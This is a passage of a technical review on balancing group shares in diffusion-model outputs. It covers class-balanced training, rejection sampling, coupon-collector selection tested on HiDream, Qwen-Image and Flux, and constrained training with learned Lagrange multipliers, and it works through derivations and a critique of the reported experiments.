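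This reduced FID from 7.38 to 6.26 and raised recall from 0.52 to 0.57. Fine-tuning an existing standard model with random classes drawn equally often brought FID down to 5.85. Adaptive augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered images and gives it the details of each alteration, achieved a similar gain on its own, with an FID of 6.16. Combining the two methods gave an FID of 5.81.

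Qin and colleagues also trained an image classifier on the long-tailed data, with and without 50,000 generated images. The classifier's recall was 0.39 without generated images, 0.44 with images from the standard model and 0.47 with images from the class-balanced model. Recall was 0.67 when the real data was balanced across all 100 classes, so adding generated images recovered only a modest part of the recall lost to class imbalance.

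Chen and colleagues also encourage sharing at high noise levels, by pulling the prediction with a class label towards the prediction without one. A second term pushes the network's internal representations of different images apart, to stop the outputs from becoming too similar. They tested the method on a long-tailed version of ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, where the class "red wine" had 13 training images. They report more varied and realistic images of rare classes than with standard training.

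Sharing can also harm rare classes. Rodriguez and Stromberg (2025) found in *CORAL* that the network's internal representations of rare classes overlap with those of common ones, and that rare classes then take on features that don't belong to them. Their method pushes the classes apart, which could still be compatible with sharing if classes should share coarse structure and differ in detail. They also found that the overlap came both from having few images of a class and from the imbalance relative to other classes, which suggests that balancing can help even when it adds no new images.

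*Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) notes that class-balancing diffusion performs well on natural images, whose classes differ more than types of skin lesion do. Men's and women's faces are also much more alike than most pairs of CIFAR classes, so the gains on CIFAR may not apply to them. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) tested replacing Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise, which has more extreme values. On a milder long-tailed dataset, whose largest class was 10 times the size of its smallest, both heavy-tailed methods recovered rare classes less well than standard diffusion.

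### Keeping one generated image in five

Resampling generated images needs no access to the training data or the model's weights. The simplest method is rejection sampling. As before, $p_i$ is the model's share of group $i$, also called its source rate, and $q_i$ is the target share. The program generates an image, determines its group and keeps it with probability

$$r_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{q_i}{p_i},\qquad M=\max_j\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

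Dividing by $M$ ensures that no probability exceeds 1. In the running example, $q/p$ is 5 for men and 0.556 for women, so $M=5$. The program keeps every man and one woman in nine. The chance of keeping an image is

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times\tfrac19=0.2=\frac1M$$

Half of that 0.2 comes from men, so the kept images are balanced. The program has to generate five images for each one it keeps. For a balanced set of 1,000 images, it would generate about 5,000 and discard about 4,000 images of women. If only 1% of the model's images showed men, the program would have to generate 50 images for each one it kept.

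No exact method can use fewer attempts on average. A set of $m$ images with the right shares contains an average of $m\,q_i$ images from group $i$, and the model needs an average of $1/p_i$ attempts to produce each one. The average total is therefore at least the largest value of $m\,q_i/p_i$ across the groups.

Rejection sampling also changes the model's distribution as little as the target shares allow. Smith and colleagues derive the distribution that meets a set of constraints while staying closest to the base model in KL divergence. When the constraints are group shares, the solution multiplies the probability of every image in a group by the same factor, as rejection sampling does. In the running example, the resulting distribution diverges from the base model by 0.51 nats, all due to the change in shares.

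### Selecting images when the model's shares are unknown

Rejection sampling requires the rate at which the model generates each group, which users of a commercial image generator rarely know. If someone aiming for 50% men assumes the model generates 10% men and the true figure is 8%, about 44% of the kept images will show men. Users could first generate some images to estimate the rates, but a precise estimate for a rare group takes many images.

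Jiang and colleagues avoid the estimate with a method they call the random demand coupon collector. The name refers to a classic problem in probability, how many packets someone must buy to complete a collection of coupons. To return $m$ images, the program does the following:

1. It draws a list of $m$ groups at random from the target. For ten images and an even target, ten coin flips might give six men and four women.
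2. It generates images and records their groups until it has at least six men and four women.
3. It fills each place on the list with a random image from the right group, without using any image twice.

The list follows the target because the program draws it before generating anything and never revises it. The source rates affect only how long step 2 takes.

For a single image, the expected cost is $\sum_i q_i/p_i$. In the running example, a request for a man takes ten images on average and a request for a woman takes 1.11, for an overall average of 5.56. Rejection sampling with known rates takes five, so not knowing the rates costs about half an image. Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact method without the rates can beat this for a single image. For $m$ images drawn independently from the target, they prove that the cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most

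$$\sqrt{m\sum_i q_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i^2}}$$

For 1,000 images in the running example, that is about 212, or 4% of the roughly 5,000 needed. The actual excess is much smaller, because the model nearly always generates enough images of women long before it generates the last required image of a man. The number of images needed still varies between runs, typically from about 4,500 to 5,500.

### Stopping before the set is complete

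Exact selection has no upper limit on the number of images it may need to generate. If only one in 10,000 generated images showed a man, a request for a single man would take 10,000 images on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for almost all source rates, no method with a fixed limit can be exact, so they also developed a version that stops early.

At any point, the images generated so far can fill some lists and not others. The early-stopping version returns a random list from the target, restricted to those it can fill. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an unrestricted draw from the target would be one of them. Given the images so far, the KL divergence of the restricted draw from the target is $-\ln\alpha$. The table shows this for a request for ten images, once the program has at least ten women:

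| Men generated so far | Chance that ten coin flips need no more men | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 1.76 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 7 | 95% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

The user can set the program to stop at a chosen divergence from the target or after a chosen number of images. Either way, it stops sooner if it can already fill the list it drew at the start. No other method could get closer to the target with the same group counts. For large sets, the version that stops at a chosen divergence also generates nearly the fewest images possible.

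In the running example, a small tolerance of 0.02 nats per returned image is enough to allow 40% men instead of 50%, which reduces the number of images generated for each one returned from five to four.

In a simulation with eight groups, whose source rates ranged from 3% to 20%, an exact method with known rates needed 4.67 images for each one returned. The early-stopping versions needed 1.85 to 2.18 to get the divergence below 0.05 nats per image. That error isn't negligible, since with two groups and an even target it corresponds to a 34/66 split. Estimating the rates first and then using rejection sampling did worse than early stopping. Even in the setting that needed the fewest images, it needed 4.2 to 4.9 for each one returned and had a divergence of 0.057 to 0.081 nats per image.

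### Tests on HiDream, Qwen-Image and Flux

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three recent text-to-image models, HiDream-O1-Image, Qwen-Image-2512 and Flux-2-dev. The target was an equal share for each of 16 groups, defined by two genders, two age bands and four racial categories. For each model and type of prompt, they generated 1,000 headshots of healthcare workers, labelled them with GPT-5.5, and simulated selecting 50 images by drawing repeatedly from this pool.

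With a prompt that didn't mention demographics, HiDream's 1,000 images covered three of the 16 groups, all of them young women. When the prompt told the model to choose a group at random, the images covered five groups, again all women. When the researchers chose the group at random themselves and named it in the prompt, all 16 groups appeared, and 97.4% of the images matched the request.

They then applied selection to the images from prompts that named the group. With a limit of 500 generated images, the divergence fell below 0.00015 nats per returned image for all three models, which with two groups would be an error of less than one percentage point. Flux generated 5.14 images for each one returned, and Qwen and HiDream about 3.10. These ratios are more informative than the near-perfect match, which mostly confirms the theory because the simulation drew from the same pools whose labels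 it measured.

Those numbers of extra images look high for HiDream, whose prompts already worked 97.4% of the time. Much of the extra generation comes from random variation. With 16 groups and only 50 places, the random list rarely matches the first 50 images, so the program has to keep generating even if the source rates are exactly right. If a prompt already produces the target distribution, returning the first 50 images samples it exactly and requires no extra generation. Selection is worthwhile when prompting fails, but a user who doesn't know the source rates can't be sure whether it has failed.

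Most of the failed prompts asked for a Hispanic person. GPT-5.5 labelled 46.9% of the resulting Flux images, 22.4% of the Qwen images and 12.7% of the HiDream images as Asian. Some of these may be labelling errors, since human raters also disagree most about the Hispanic category.

Selection was more clearly useful for group photographs. The target was an equal share for each of eight combinations of gender, age and race among three people. When the prompt specified the combination, only 21.9% of HiDream's images matched it. But 62.4% showed one of the eight target combinations, so an image that failed one request could often be used for another. With a limit of 1,000 generated images, selection reduced the divergence to 0.00036 nats and required generating 11.85 images for each one returned.

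### Matching a whole set

The coupon collector returns images whose groups are distributed like independent draws from the target. A set of ten therefore contains exactly five men only about a quarter of the time, and sometimes contains three or seven. The average share of men is one half, as it would be if every set contained exactly five, but the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each possible combination of groups across the ten images, is different.

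The difference matters for anything that depends on pairs of images. With independent draws, two images in a set of ten show the same gender half of the time. If the set always has five of each, they match in four pairs out of nine (44%), because picking one man leaves four men and five women. With more groups, the relative gap is wider. In a set of 50 spread as evenly as possible over 16 groups, 4.4% of pairs come from the same group, compared with 6.25% for independent draws.

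Jiang and colleagues demonstrate this with an audit of a face-recognition program. The audit measures how often the program mistakes two different people for the same person, which happens mostly within groups. They treated each generated face as a different person and compared three ways of choosing 50 faces:

| Model | Independent draws from the target (ideal) | Early-stopping coupon collector | Shares matched as closely as possible |
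|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 0.270% | 0.257% | 0.205% |
| Qwen | 5.610% | 5.295% | 4.089% |
| HiDream | 6.404% | 6.099% | 4.670% |

Matching the shares overstated the face-recognition program's accuracy by about a quarter for each model. The collector, limited here to 200 generated images, came within about 6% of the ideal figure.

An exact split may be better for other purposes. Someone who wants ten pictures of doctors for a brochure probably prefers five men and five women to a random number of each. The coupon collector can also produce an exact split, because step 1 works with any joint distribution, including one that allows only lists with exactly five men.

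### What selection can and cannot change

The program picks at random among images with the same group label, so selection doesn't change the distribution of images within each group or lower their quality.

The same property preserves any flaws. In the face-recognition test, the program judged 94.7% of HiDream's same-group pairs to show the same person, compared with 83.0% for Qwen and 3.7% for Flux. These figures depend on the similarity threshold, but they suggest that HiDream repeatedly generated almost the same face for each group. Selecting from HiDream's images could therefore achieve exactly the intended share of each group and still leave the faces within each group nearly identical.

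Changing a group's share of the data also changes the frequency of features correlated with that group. When Jiang and colleagues selected written patient profiles by the social vulnerability of their postcodes, the fraction from areas with high housing costs fell from 60% to between 35% and 41%, although they had set no target for housing costs. In face images, balancing gender would change the frequency of beards and make-up.

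Selection can't supply a group that the model never generates. In 1,000 images that HiDream generated from the neutral prompt, 13 of the 16 groups were missing. Each missing group's true share could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, giving all groups equal shares would require generating at least 21 images for each one returned. If a group's share is zero, no number of images would be enough, and the user would have to change the prompt or the model.

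Nor can selection correct the classifier that sorts the images. The classifier in the earlier example, which recognises 90% of men and 98% of women, labels 108 of every 1,000 images from the base model as men, but 18 of those are women. It labels the other 892 as women, including 10 men. A set with equal numbers of each label is then only

$$0.5\times\frac{90}{108}+0.5\times\frac{10}{892}\approx42\%$$

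men, although the labels look perfectly balanced.

Jiang and colleagues describe a way to compensate by changing the target for the labels. Here the user would request 59.5% "men" to get 50% in reality. To do this, the user must know how often each label is wrong for this particular model, which in practice means having people check a sample of its images. Even then, no target could produce a set with 90% men, because only 83% of the images labelled as men really show men. Men whom the classifier tends to mistake for women would also still be under-represented among the men in the selected images.

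## Training a diffusion model under distribution constraints

Reweighting and resampling require someone to work out the size of the correction before training starts. In the constrained training method of Khalafi and colleagues (2024), the user instead states a condition that the finished model has to meet, and the training program determines how strong the correction must be. The condition is a distribution constraint, which applies to the generated images as a population. A model that generates 90% women can therefore violate it, even though no single image of a woman can.

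### A limit on the distance from each group

Let $q$ be the distribution of the training data, $q^1,\dots,q^k$ the distributions of the minority groups, and $p$ the distribution of the model's images. The problem is

$$\min_p\; D(q\,\|\,p)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D(q^i\,\|\,p)\le b_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,k$$

Constrained training minimises the same KL divergence as ordinary training, but each constraint sets a threshold $b_i$ on how far the model may be from the images of one group. The divergence $D(q^i\,\|\,p)$ is an average over that group's images, so it is large when the model rarely generates anything like them.

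The running example needs one constraint, for men. Suppose the model's men look exactly like the men in the photographs and make up a share $m$ of its output. For any man's photograph $x$, the model's density is then $m$ times the density among men, and

$$D(q_M\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_M}\left[\log\frac{q_M(x)}{m\,q_M(x)}\right]=-\ln m$$

The base model generates 10% men, which gives a divergence of 2.303 nats. A threshold of $\ln 2\approx0.693$ nats requires at least 50% men. A model with 80% men would also satisfy the constraint, but it would be 1.15 nats from the training data, compared with 0.37 for an even split, so the minimisation stops at 50%.

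This conversion from thresholds to shares assumes that the faces of generated men have the same distribution as those of real men. The constraint limits the sum of two errors, one from generating men too rarely and one from generating them badly. If the generated men differed from real men by 0.2 nats, the divergence would be $-\ln m+0.2$, and the same threshold of 0.693 nats would require at least 61% men. If they differed by more than 0.693 nats, no share of men could meet the threshold.

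### Turning the constraint into a price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraints into the loss. Each gets a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$, its dual variable, and the result is the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\lambda)=D(q\,\|\,p)+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(D(q^i\,\|\,p)-b_i\big)$$

While the model violates a constraint, the bracket is positive, and a larger $\lambda_i$ makes the violation more expensive.

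For fixed multipliers $\lambda$, minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ over models is an unconstrained problem, and $g(\lambda)$ denotes the minimum value. When a model meets the constraints, every bracketed term in $\mathcal{L}$ is zero or negative, so $g(\lambda)$ is a lower bound on the smallest divergence from the data among such models. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that maximize this bound.

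In the running example with a threshold of $\ln 2$, $g$ is 0 at $\lambda=0$, 0.310 at 0.4, 0.368 at 0.8 and 0.121 at 2. It peaks at $\lambda=0.8$, where it exactly equals the divergence of an even split from the training data. The best lower bound therefore equals the true answer, a property called strong duality.

Strong duality holds because KL divergence is convex in $p$, so the divergence of a mixture of two distributions from the data is at most the weighted average of their separate divergences, with the same weights as the mixture. Khalafi and colleagues prove strong duality for any number of groups, provided that some model satisfies every constraint with strict inequality.

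The multiplier $\lambda$ at the peak is the rate at which loosening the threshold brings the model closer to the training data. Loosening it by 0.01 nats would bring the model about 0.008 nats closer.

### Why the solution is a mixture

Apart from constants, each divergence in the Lagrangian is an average of $-\log p(x)$ over a set of images. Adding the average over all the data to $\lambda$ times the average over men gives, up to scale, one average over a pooled collection. Minimising the Lagrangian at fixed multipliers is therefore the same as minimising $D(q_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,p)$, where

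$$q_{\text{mix}}=\frac{q+\sum_i\lambda_i q^i}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The minimum is zero and occurs at $p=q_{\text{mix}}$. Together with strong duality, this gives the central theorem that the best constrained model generates a mixture of the original data and the minority distributions, where the optimal multipliers set the proportions.

For the 10,000 faces, the share of men in the mixture is $(0.1+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. Setting it to one half gives $0.1+\lambda=0.5+0.5\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.8$. Other thresholds work the same way:

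| Threshold (nats) | Smallest share of men allowed | Optimal $\lambda$ | Divergence from the training data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.303 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.386 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.693 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.288 | 75% | 2.6 | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 2.303 the base model already complies, so the constraint costs nothing and its multiplier is zero.

### Thresholds on the loss, and demands that can't be met

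A training program can't compute these divergences, but it can compute the denoising loss. For each group, this loss equals the divergence plus the group's differential entropy $h_i$, a constant that measures how varied the group's images are. Limiting the divergence to $b_i$ therefore corresponds to limiting the likelihood bound behind the loss to $\bar b_i=b_i+h_i$.

For groups that don't overlap with one another or with the main data, Khalafi and colleagues derive the optimal multipliers in closed form:

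$$\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\sum_j\lambda_j}=e^{\,h_i-\bar b_i}$$

The left-hand side is the share of group $i$ in the mixture. A tighter limit raises the share, and if two groups have the same limit $\bar b$, the more varied group gets more of the output. An extra 0.69 nats of entropy doubles a group's share. Entropy affects the share only because the limits are on the loss. With limits on the divergence itself, the entropy cancels and the share is $e^{-b_i}$.

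The formula doesn't fit the running example because the men are already part of the main data. It would give $\lambda=1$ and 55% men. Khalafi and colleagues say the derivation is similar for minorities inside the data but omit the details. The correct condition here is $(0.1+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)=e^{-b}$, which again gives $\lambda=0.8$.

For non-overlapping groups, the constraints are feasible exactly when

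$$\sum_i e^{\,h_i-\bar b_i}<1$$

The required shares must add up to less than 100%, leaving a share for the original data. If they add up to more, the dual function has no maximum and the multipliers grow without limit. For example, the constraints could not require 60% of generated faces to be men and 50% to be women.

Loss thresholds are very hard to choose by hand because doing so requires knowing the entropy of a group, such as men's faces, far more precisely than anyone does. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, so an error of only 0.0001 nats per number would add up to 1.2 nats and make the group's resulting share wrong by a factor of about 3.4.

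### The training loop

The ideal algorithm trains a model to completion for the current multipliers, measures each group's loss, adjusts the multipliers and starts again. With perfect training, a threshold of $\ln 2$ and a step size of 0.3, the share of men would rise from 10% to 39%, then 42%, then 44%, and continue towards 50% in steps that shrink as the violation shrinks.

Training a diffusion model to completion dozens of times would be far too expensive. The practical algorithm alternates short bursts of training with small changes to the multipliers:

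1. Set every $\lambda_i$ to zero, so that training starts out as ordinary training.
2. Draw one batch from the main dataset and one from each minority group's own dataset, the constraint set.
3. Add noise to all the images and compute the network's squared error in predicting that noise. Write $\ell$ for the loss on the main batch and $\ell_i$ for the loss on group $i$'s batch.
4. Adjust the network's weights with the gradient of $\ell+\sum_i\lambda_i\ell_i$.
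5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times. All the reported experiments used two updates of the network for each update of the multipliers.
6. Update each multiplier with $\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(\ell_i-\tilde b_i)\big)$, where $\tilde b_i$ is the threshold on the loss and $\eta$ the step size.
7. Go back to step 2.

In step 6, each group's multiplier rises while the group's loss is above the threshold and falls while the loss is below it, but it can't become negative. A negative multiplier would reward the network for a higher loss on that group.

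The loop needs a constraint set for each group, so someone has to collect or label minority images. It does not need a classifier to compute density ratios. It adds little computation, because step 6 reuses losses from step 3. The main overhead is memory for an extra batch per group. Training on digits or faces took two to three hours on two consumer graphics cards. Generation takes the same amount of computation as with an ordinary model, because the multipliers are used only during training.

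### The version used in the minority experiments

For the experiments on under-represented groups, Khalafi and colleagues avoided choosing thresholds. They used a variant called resilient constrained learning, which allows the program to loosen a constraint at a price. With one group, the problem becomes

$$\min\;\ell+\frac{u^2}{4\gamma}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \ell_1\le u$$

The threshold is zero, $u$ is the amount by which the program exceeds it, and $\gamma$ sets the price of doing so. The Lagrangian is $\ell+u^2/(4\gamma)+\lambda(\ell_1-u)$. For a given $\lambda$, the cheapest relaxation is $u=2\gamma\lambda$. Substituting it leaves

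$$\ell+\lambda\,\ell_1-\gamma\lambda^2$$

The relaxation has disappeared, and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier has taken its place. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $\ell_1-2\gamma\lambda$, so step 6 of the loop becomes

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\ell_1-2\gamma\lambda)\big)$$

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the same kind of update for transformers. According to *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), the penalty regularises the dual function, which helps explain why resilient problems are easier to solve.

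The multiplier stops moving when the bracket is zero:

$$\lambda=\frac{\ell_1}{2\gamma}$$

This resting point does not depend on a target share. In the face experiment $\gamma$ was 0.005, which makes $\lambda$ equal to 100 times the group's loss. In the running example, a loss of 0.008 on men's photographs would give $\lambda=0.8$ and exactly half men. A loss of 0.004 would give 36% men, and a loss of 0.02 would give 70%. To aim for one half, the user would have to set $\gamma$ to the men's final loss divided by 1.6, but that loss is unknown before training. In practice the user would still have to guess, trying several values of $\gamma$ and counting how many of the generated images show men.

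The loss also never reaches zero, because even a perfect network can't exactly predict the noise added to an image. The multiplier therefore stays positive when the shares are right. If half of the 10,000 photographs had already been of men, a loss of 0.008 would still give $\lambda=0.8$, and the model would generate 72% men.

A group can have a high loss for reasons other than rarity. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds, mainly by analyzing Gaussian mixtures, that the variance of a class is one of the main factors determining when a diffusion model learns it. Two groups of the same size could therefore have different multipliers. Giving extra weight to a group that is hard to learn may well improve its images, but improving them is a different aim from matching a target distribution.

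Khalafi and colleagues call $\gamma$ the relaxation cost, although in their update a larger $\gamma$ penalizes relaxation less. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies constraints to the fine-tuning of language models, proves that the original constraints are restored as the penalty for relaxing them goes to infinity, which here corresponds to $\gamma$ going to zero. With a threshold of zero, this limit would be useless because $\lambda$ would grow without bound and the model would generate almost only men.

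A small $\gamma$ also makes the multiplier change slowly. If the group's loss is steady, each update moves the multiplier a fraction $2\gamma\eta$ of the remaining distance to the value where it settles. This fraction was 1.8% in the digit experiment and 0.1% in the face experiment.

### What the guarantee assumes

The mixture theorem applies to distributions, but training adjusts a network's weights, and the problem isn't convex in those weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights usually gives a network that performs worse. If the problem were convex, the average of two equally good solutions would be at least as good as either. Without convexity, even the best multipliers may leave a gap between the lower bound and the true optimum, and the model they produce may not solve the constrained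 problem.

Khalafi and colleagues get round this by showing that a flexible network comes close to the convex case. Ding (2026), in *Controllable Generative Diffusion Models*, a talk by one of the three, sketches the argument. If the network can approximate every relevant score function to within an error $\nu$, its dual function stays within a multiple of $\nu$ of the ideal one. Two strongly curved functions that are this close must peak near each other, so the multipliers differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{\nu}$. Ignoring constants, the total variation between the trained model and the ideal mixture is then at most

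$$\frac{d^2\log^3T}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\nu}+\sqrt d\,\log^2T\;\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an image, $T$ the number of noise steps and $\varepsilon$ the error of the learned score.

The result requires five things:

- Some model meets all the constraints with room to spare.
- The images have bounded values.
- The score error is small for every mixture, whatever the multipliers.
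- The network is flexible, so that $\nu$ is small.
- No constraint is redundant given the others.

Most of these are reasonable for photographs. The third is the most demanding, because a network is likely to learn the score badly for a group with few photographs.

The bound shows how the error changes as training improves, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate for a real model. For a digit image with 784 pixels and 1,000 noise steps, the first term alone is about 6 million, ignoring constants, while total variation never exceeds 1.

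Another theorem allows for incomplete training and noisy estimates of the loss, which add error terms for the unfinished optimisation and the step size. It applies to the best multipliers reached during training, which may not be the last ones. Identifying them would require training a model to completion for each candidate. Neither theorem covers the resilient version, which solves a different problem because it sets the thresholds to zero and adds a penalty.

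Stopping each round of training early also leaves the network behind its target, because the target mixture changes with the multipliers and two updates are not enough to learn the new one. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, warn that the resulting model blends past targets instead of matching the final one. They tested this on the allocation of transmission power among 200 wireless users, each of whom needed a minimum average data rate. Some models had nearly the right multipliers but still left too many users below the minimum. Dual training became competitive only after they froze the multipliers and continued to train the network, which took more than ten times as many outer iterations as their new method.

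Their network learned from a formula instead of examples, so the effect may differ in size for faces. The resilient version's multipliers change slowly, which should also reduce the effect. Even so, freezing $\lambda$ near the end of training and continuing with it fixed is an easy precaution.

### Results on digits, faces and objects

Khalafi and colleagues tested the resilient version on three datasets. They removed many of the 4s, 5s and 7s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For CelebA, they kept the existing 42% share of men and put the constraint on men. They also used ten ImageNet classes and made cassette players, French horns and golf balls rare. The ImageNet model was a latent diffusion model, which, like Stable Diffusion, adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image.

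They generated 15,000 images from each model and measured FID against balanced reference images, so a model's score improves with better balance as well as better images.

| Dataset | Main dataset | Constraint set | $\gamma$ | FID, ordinary training | FID, constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31,000 | 5,000 | 0.09 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| CelebA | 12,500 | 500 | 0.005 | 19.6 | 11.6 |
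| ImageNet, ten classes | 2,000 | 64 | 0.025 | 36.0 | 27.3 |

FID improved in all three cases. Bar charts of the generated classes also show more images of the rare groups and a more even spread. These charts are the most direct evidence that the method works as intended, although the paper doesn't give the shares as numbers or report the final multipliers.

The eight-point drop in FID on CelebA is hard to explain by better balance alone. The men's share had to rise only from 42% to 50%, which calls for an ideal multiplier of 0.16. In the earlier one-feature example of FID, a shift of that size changes the distance by 0.03, compared with 0.70 for a shift from 10% to 50%. Either the ordinary model generated far fewer than 42% men, or much of the drop came from something else, such as better faces or chance.

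Khalafi and colleagues report no error bars, so chance is difficult to rule out. In the checklist that accompanies the paper, they mark the question about statistical significance as not applicable and point to the FID scores instead. In a separate test on an unbalanced subset of MNIST, they trained constrained models with four combinations of batch sizes. FID was 16.6 and 16.7 with 16 images in each constraint batch, and 20.6 and 20.2 with 64. This difference of about four points is larger than the 2.5-point improvement on MNIST in the main experiment. The main experiment used one of the same combinations, which scored 20.2 in the separate test but 13.4 in the main experiment, so the two set-ups must have differed in some other way.

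The constrained and ordinary models may also have received different amounts of data and training. The paper doesn't make clear whether the constraint-set sizes are per class or in total. If each rare digit had 5,000 constraint images, most of them can't have come from the main dataset, which would have only 3,100 images per digit if split evenly and had fewer for the rare digits. The constrained model would then have learned from more examples than the ordinary one. For ImageNet, the constrained model started from the trained ordinary model's weights, so part of its improvement could be due to longer training.

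The model may have copied images from the ImageNet constraint sets. If each rare class had 64 images, every constraint batch could contain the complete set, since a batch also held 64. Even at a multiplier of 0.1, each of those images would count about three times as much as an image in the main dataset. Khalafi and colleagues report no check for copied images in these experiments, and copying would not reliably show up in FID or the bar charts.

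All three experiments compare constrained training only with ordinary training, not with weighting or oversampling, so they can't show whether the constraint did anything that a fixed weight would not have done.

A fourth experiment used the constraint to preserve a model's existing abilities during fine-tuning. Khalafi and colleagues trained a model on every digit except 9, then fine-tuned it on 200 images of 9s. The model soon overfitted to the new images unless its divergence from the original model was constrained. With a fixed limit on that divergence, it generated both the new digit and the old ones, and FID fell from 45.9 to 25.2. The roles are reversed here, with the new images as the main dataset and the old model's output as the group to protect.

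Measuring that divergence properly would have required running the old model each time to produce partly denoised images. To save time, the program compared the two models' predictions on random noise instead. The experiment therefore shows that keeping the predictions similar prevents forgetting, but it didn't enforce the theory's limit on KL divergence.

### Work since 2024

*Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, extends the framework by putting constraints on reward scores when fine-tuning a trained model and on the distances between several models when combining them.

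Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, reverse the direction of the constraint. To make a model forget something, they require its divergence from the unwanted images to be at least $b$, not at most $b$. This problem isn't convex even for distributions, but they prove that strong duality still holds. One of their solutions subtracts the unwanted distribution from the data instead of adding a wanted one:

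$$p(x)\propto q(x)-\lambda\,q_{\text{unwanted}}(x)$$

In principle, this could also balance the running example. Requiring a divergence of at least $\ln 2$ from women's photographs would limit women to half of the output. The multiplier is again 0.8, since $0.9-0.8$ leaves equal amounts of women and men. The experiments removed concepts and images from a text-to-image model and did not test balancing groups, but they provide some evidence for learned multipliers over fixed weights. Learned weights achieved the forgetting while changing the original model less than giving every image to be forgotten the same weight.

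Hadou and colleagues update the multiplier during generation instead of training. Their network receives $\lambda$ as an input, and the program adjusts $\lambda$ at each denoising step according to how well a whole batch of samples meets the constraints. They tested this on artificial data, wireless networks and investment portfolios, but not on images of people.

The 2024 paper proposed reducing bias in text-to-image models as a next step, but the later papers on these models have had other goals. In March 2026, Ding was still using the 2024 results to illustrate fairness. No independent group appears to have published a replication of those results.

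## What constraints add to reweighting and resampling

Constrained training uses a learned multiplier instead of a fixed weight. In the running example, if the network is perfect, the learned multiplier produces the same weights as counting the men and women in the photographs. Constrained training can therefore only have an advantage when the network is imperfect, labels are missing or data is limited.

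### The same weights from the constraint

Write $\ell_j$ for the denoising loss of photograph $j$. Once the multiplier has settled at 0.8, the program minimises the average loss over all 10,000 photographs plus 0.8 times the average over the 1,000 men:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{\text{all}}\ell_j+\frac{0.8}{1{,}000}\sum_{\text{men}}\ell_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big(9\sum_{\text{men}}\ell_j+\sum_{\text{women}}\ell_j\Big)$$

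A man's photograph counts once in the average over everyone and eight more times in the average over men, which divides by 1,000 instead of 10,000. Each man's photograph therefore has a weight of 9, and each woman's has a weight of 1. These weights add up to 18,000 over the 10,000 photographs, so dividing them by 1.8 makes the average weight 1. The resulting weights, 5 for each man's photograph and 0.556 for each woman's, are the importance weights for an even split.

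Dividing a loss by a constant doesn't change which network minimises it. It would barely change the training steps either, because Khalafi and colleagues used a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients.

With several groups, let $\pi_i$ be the share of group $i$ in the data and $\lambda_i$ its multiplier. The weight of each image in the group is

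$$w_i=\frac{1+\lambda_i/\pi_i}{1+\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

The table shows this for the four CelebA groups that Kim and colleagues used, with a target of 25% each. The constraints limit the divergence from each of the last three groups to $\ln 4\approx1.386$ nats.

| Group | Share of data | Multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, other hair | 46.5% | 0 | 0.54 |
| Men, other hair | 29.6% | 0.17 | 0.84 |
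| Women, black hair | 11.5% | 0.35 | 2.17 |
| Men, black hair | 12.4% | 0.34 | 2.02 |

Each group's weight equals its target share divided by its share of the data. Men without black hair start above 25% but still need a constraint, because raising the shares of the two black-haired groups would otherwise push theirs down to about 19%.

Balanced sampling reaches the same distribution by drawing men's photographs half the time. The constrained training loop is also mostly oversampling. With the batch sizes from the MNIST experiment, each step on the running example would use 128 photographs from the full collection and 64 more of men. About 40% of the photographs would show men, and each photograph in the extra batch would count 1.6 times as much as one in the main batch. The loop therefore avoids most of the gradient noise that comes from weighting some images nine times as heavily as others.

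### Counts, reference sets and losses

The methods need different information to find these weights. Weighting or resampling by counts needs a group label for every photograph. Kim and colleagues' method needs a reference set with the right proportions instead of group labels. Constrained training needs labelled images of men but no labels for the other photographs.

The saving in labels is smaller than it looks. For an even target, the multiplier is $\lambda=1-2\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of men in the data. Labelling 500 randomly chosen photographs would estimate $\pi$ with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the estimated $\lambda$ would usually fall between 0.75 and 0.85. With $\lambda$ fixed anywhere in that range, a perfect network would generate between 48.5% and 51.4% men. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to set the correction accurately, without any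 threshold on the loss.

A constraint also sets a minimum share, whereas weights set exact shares. Suppose 70% of the photographs showed men. A constraint that requires at least 50% men would already be satisfied, so its multiplier would stay at zero and the model would generate 70% men. Weights for an even split would bring the share down to 50%. To get close to an even split with constraints, the user would have to constrain both groups. Limits of 0.70 nats on each would keep the share of men between 49.7% and 50.3%.

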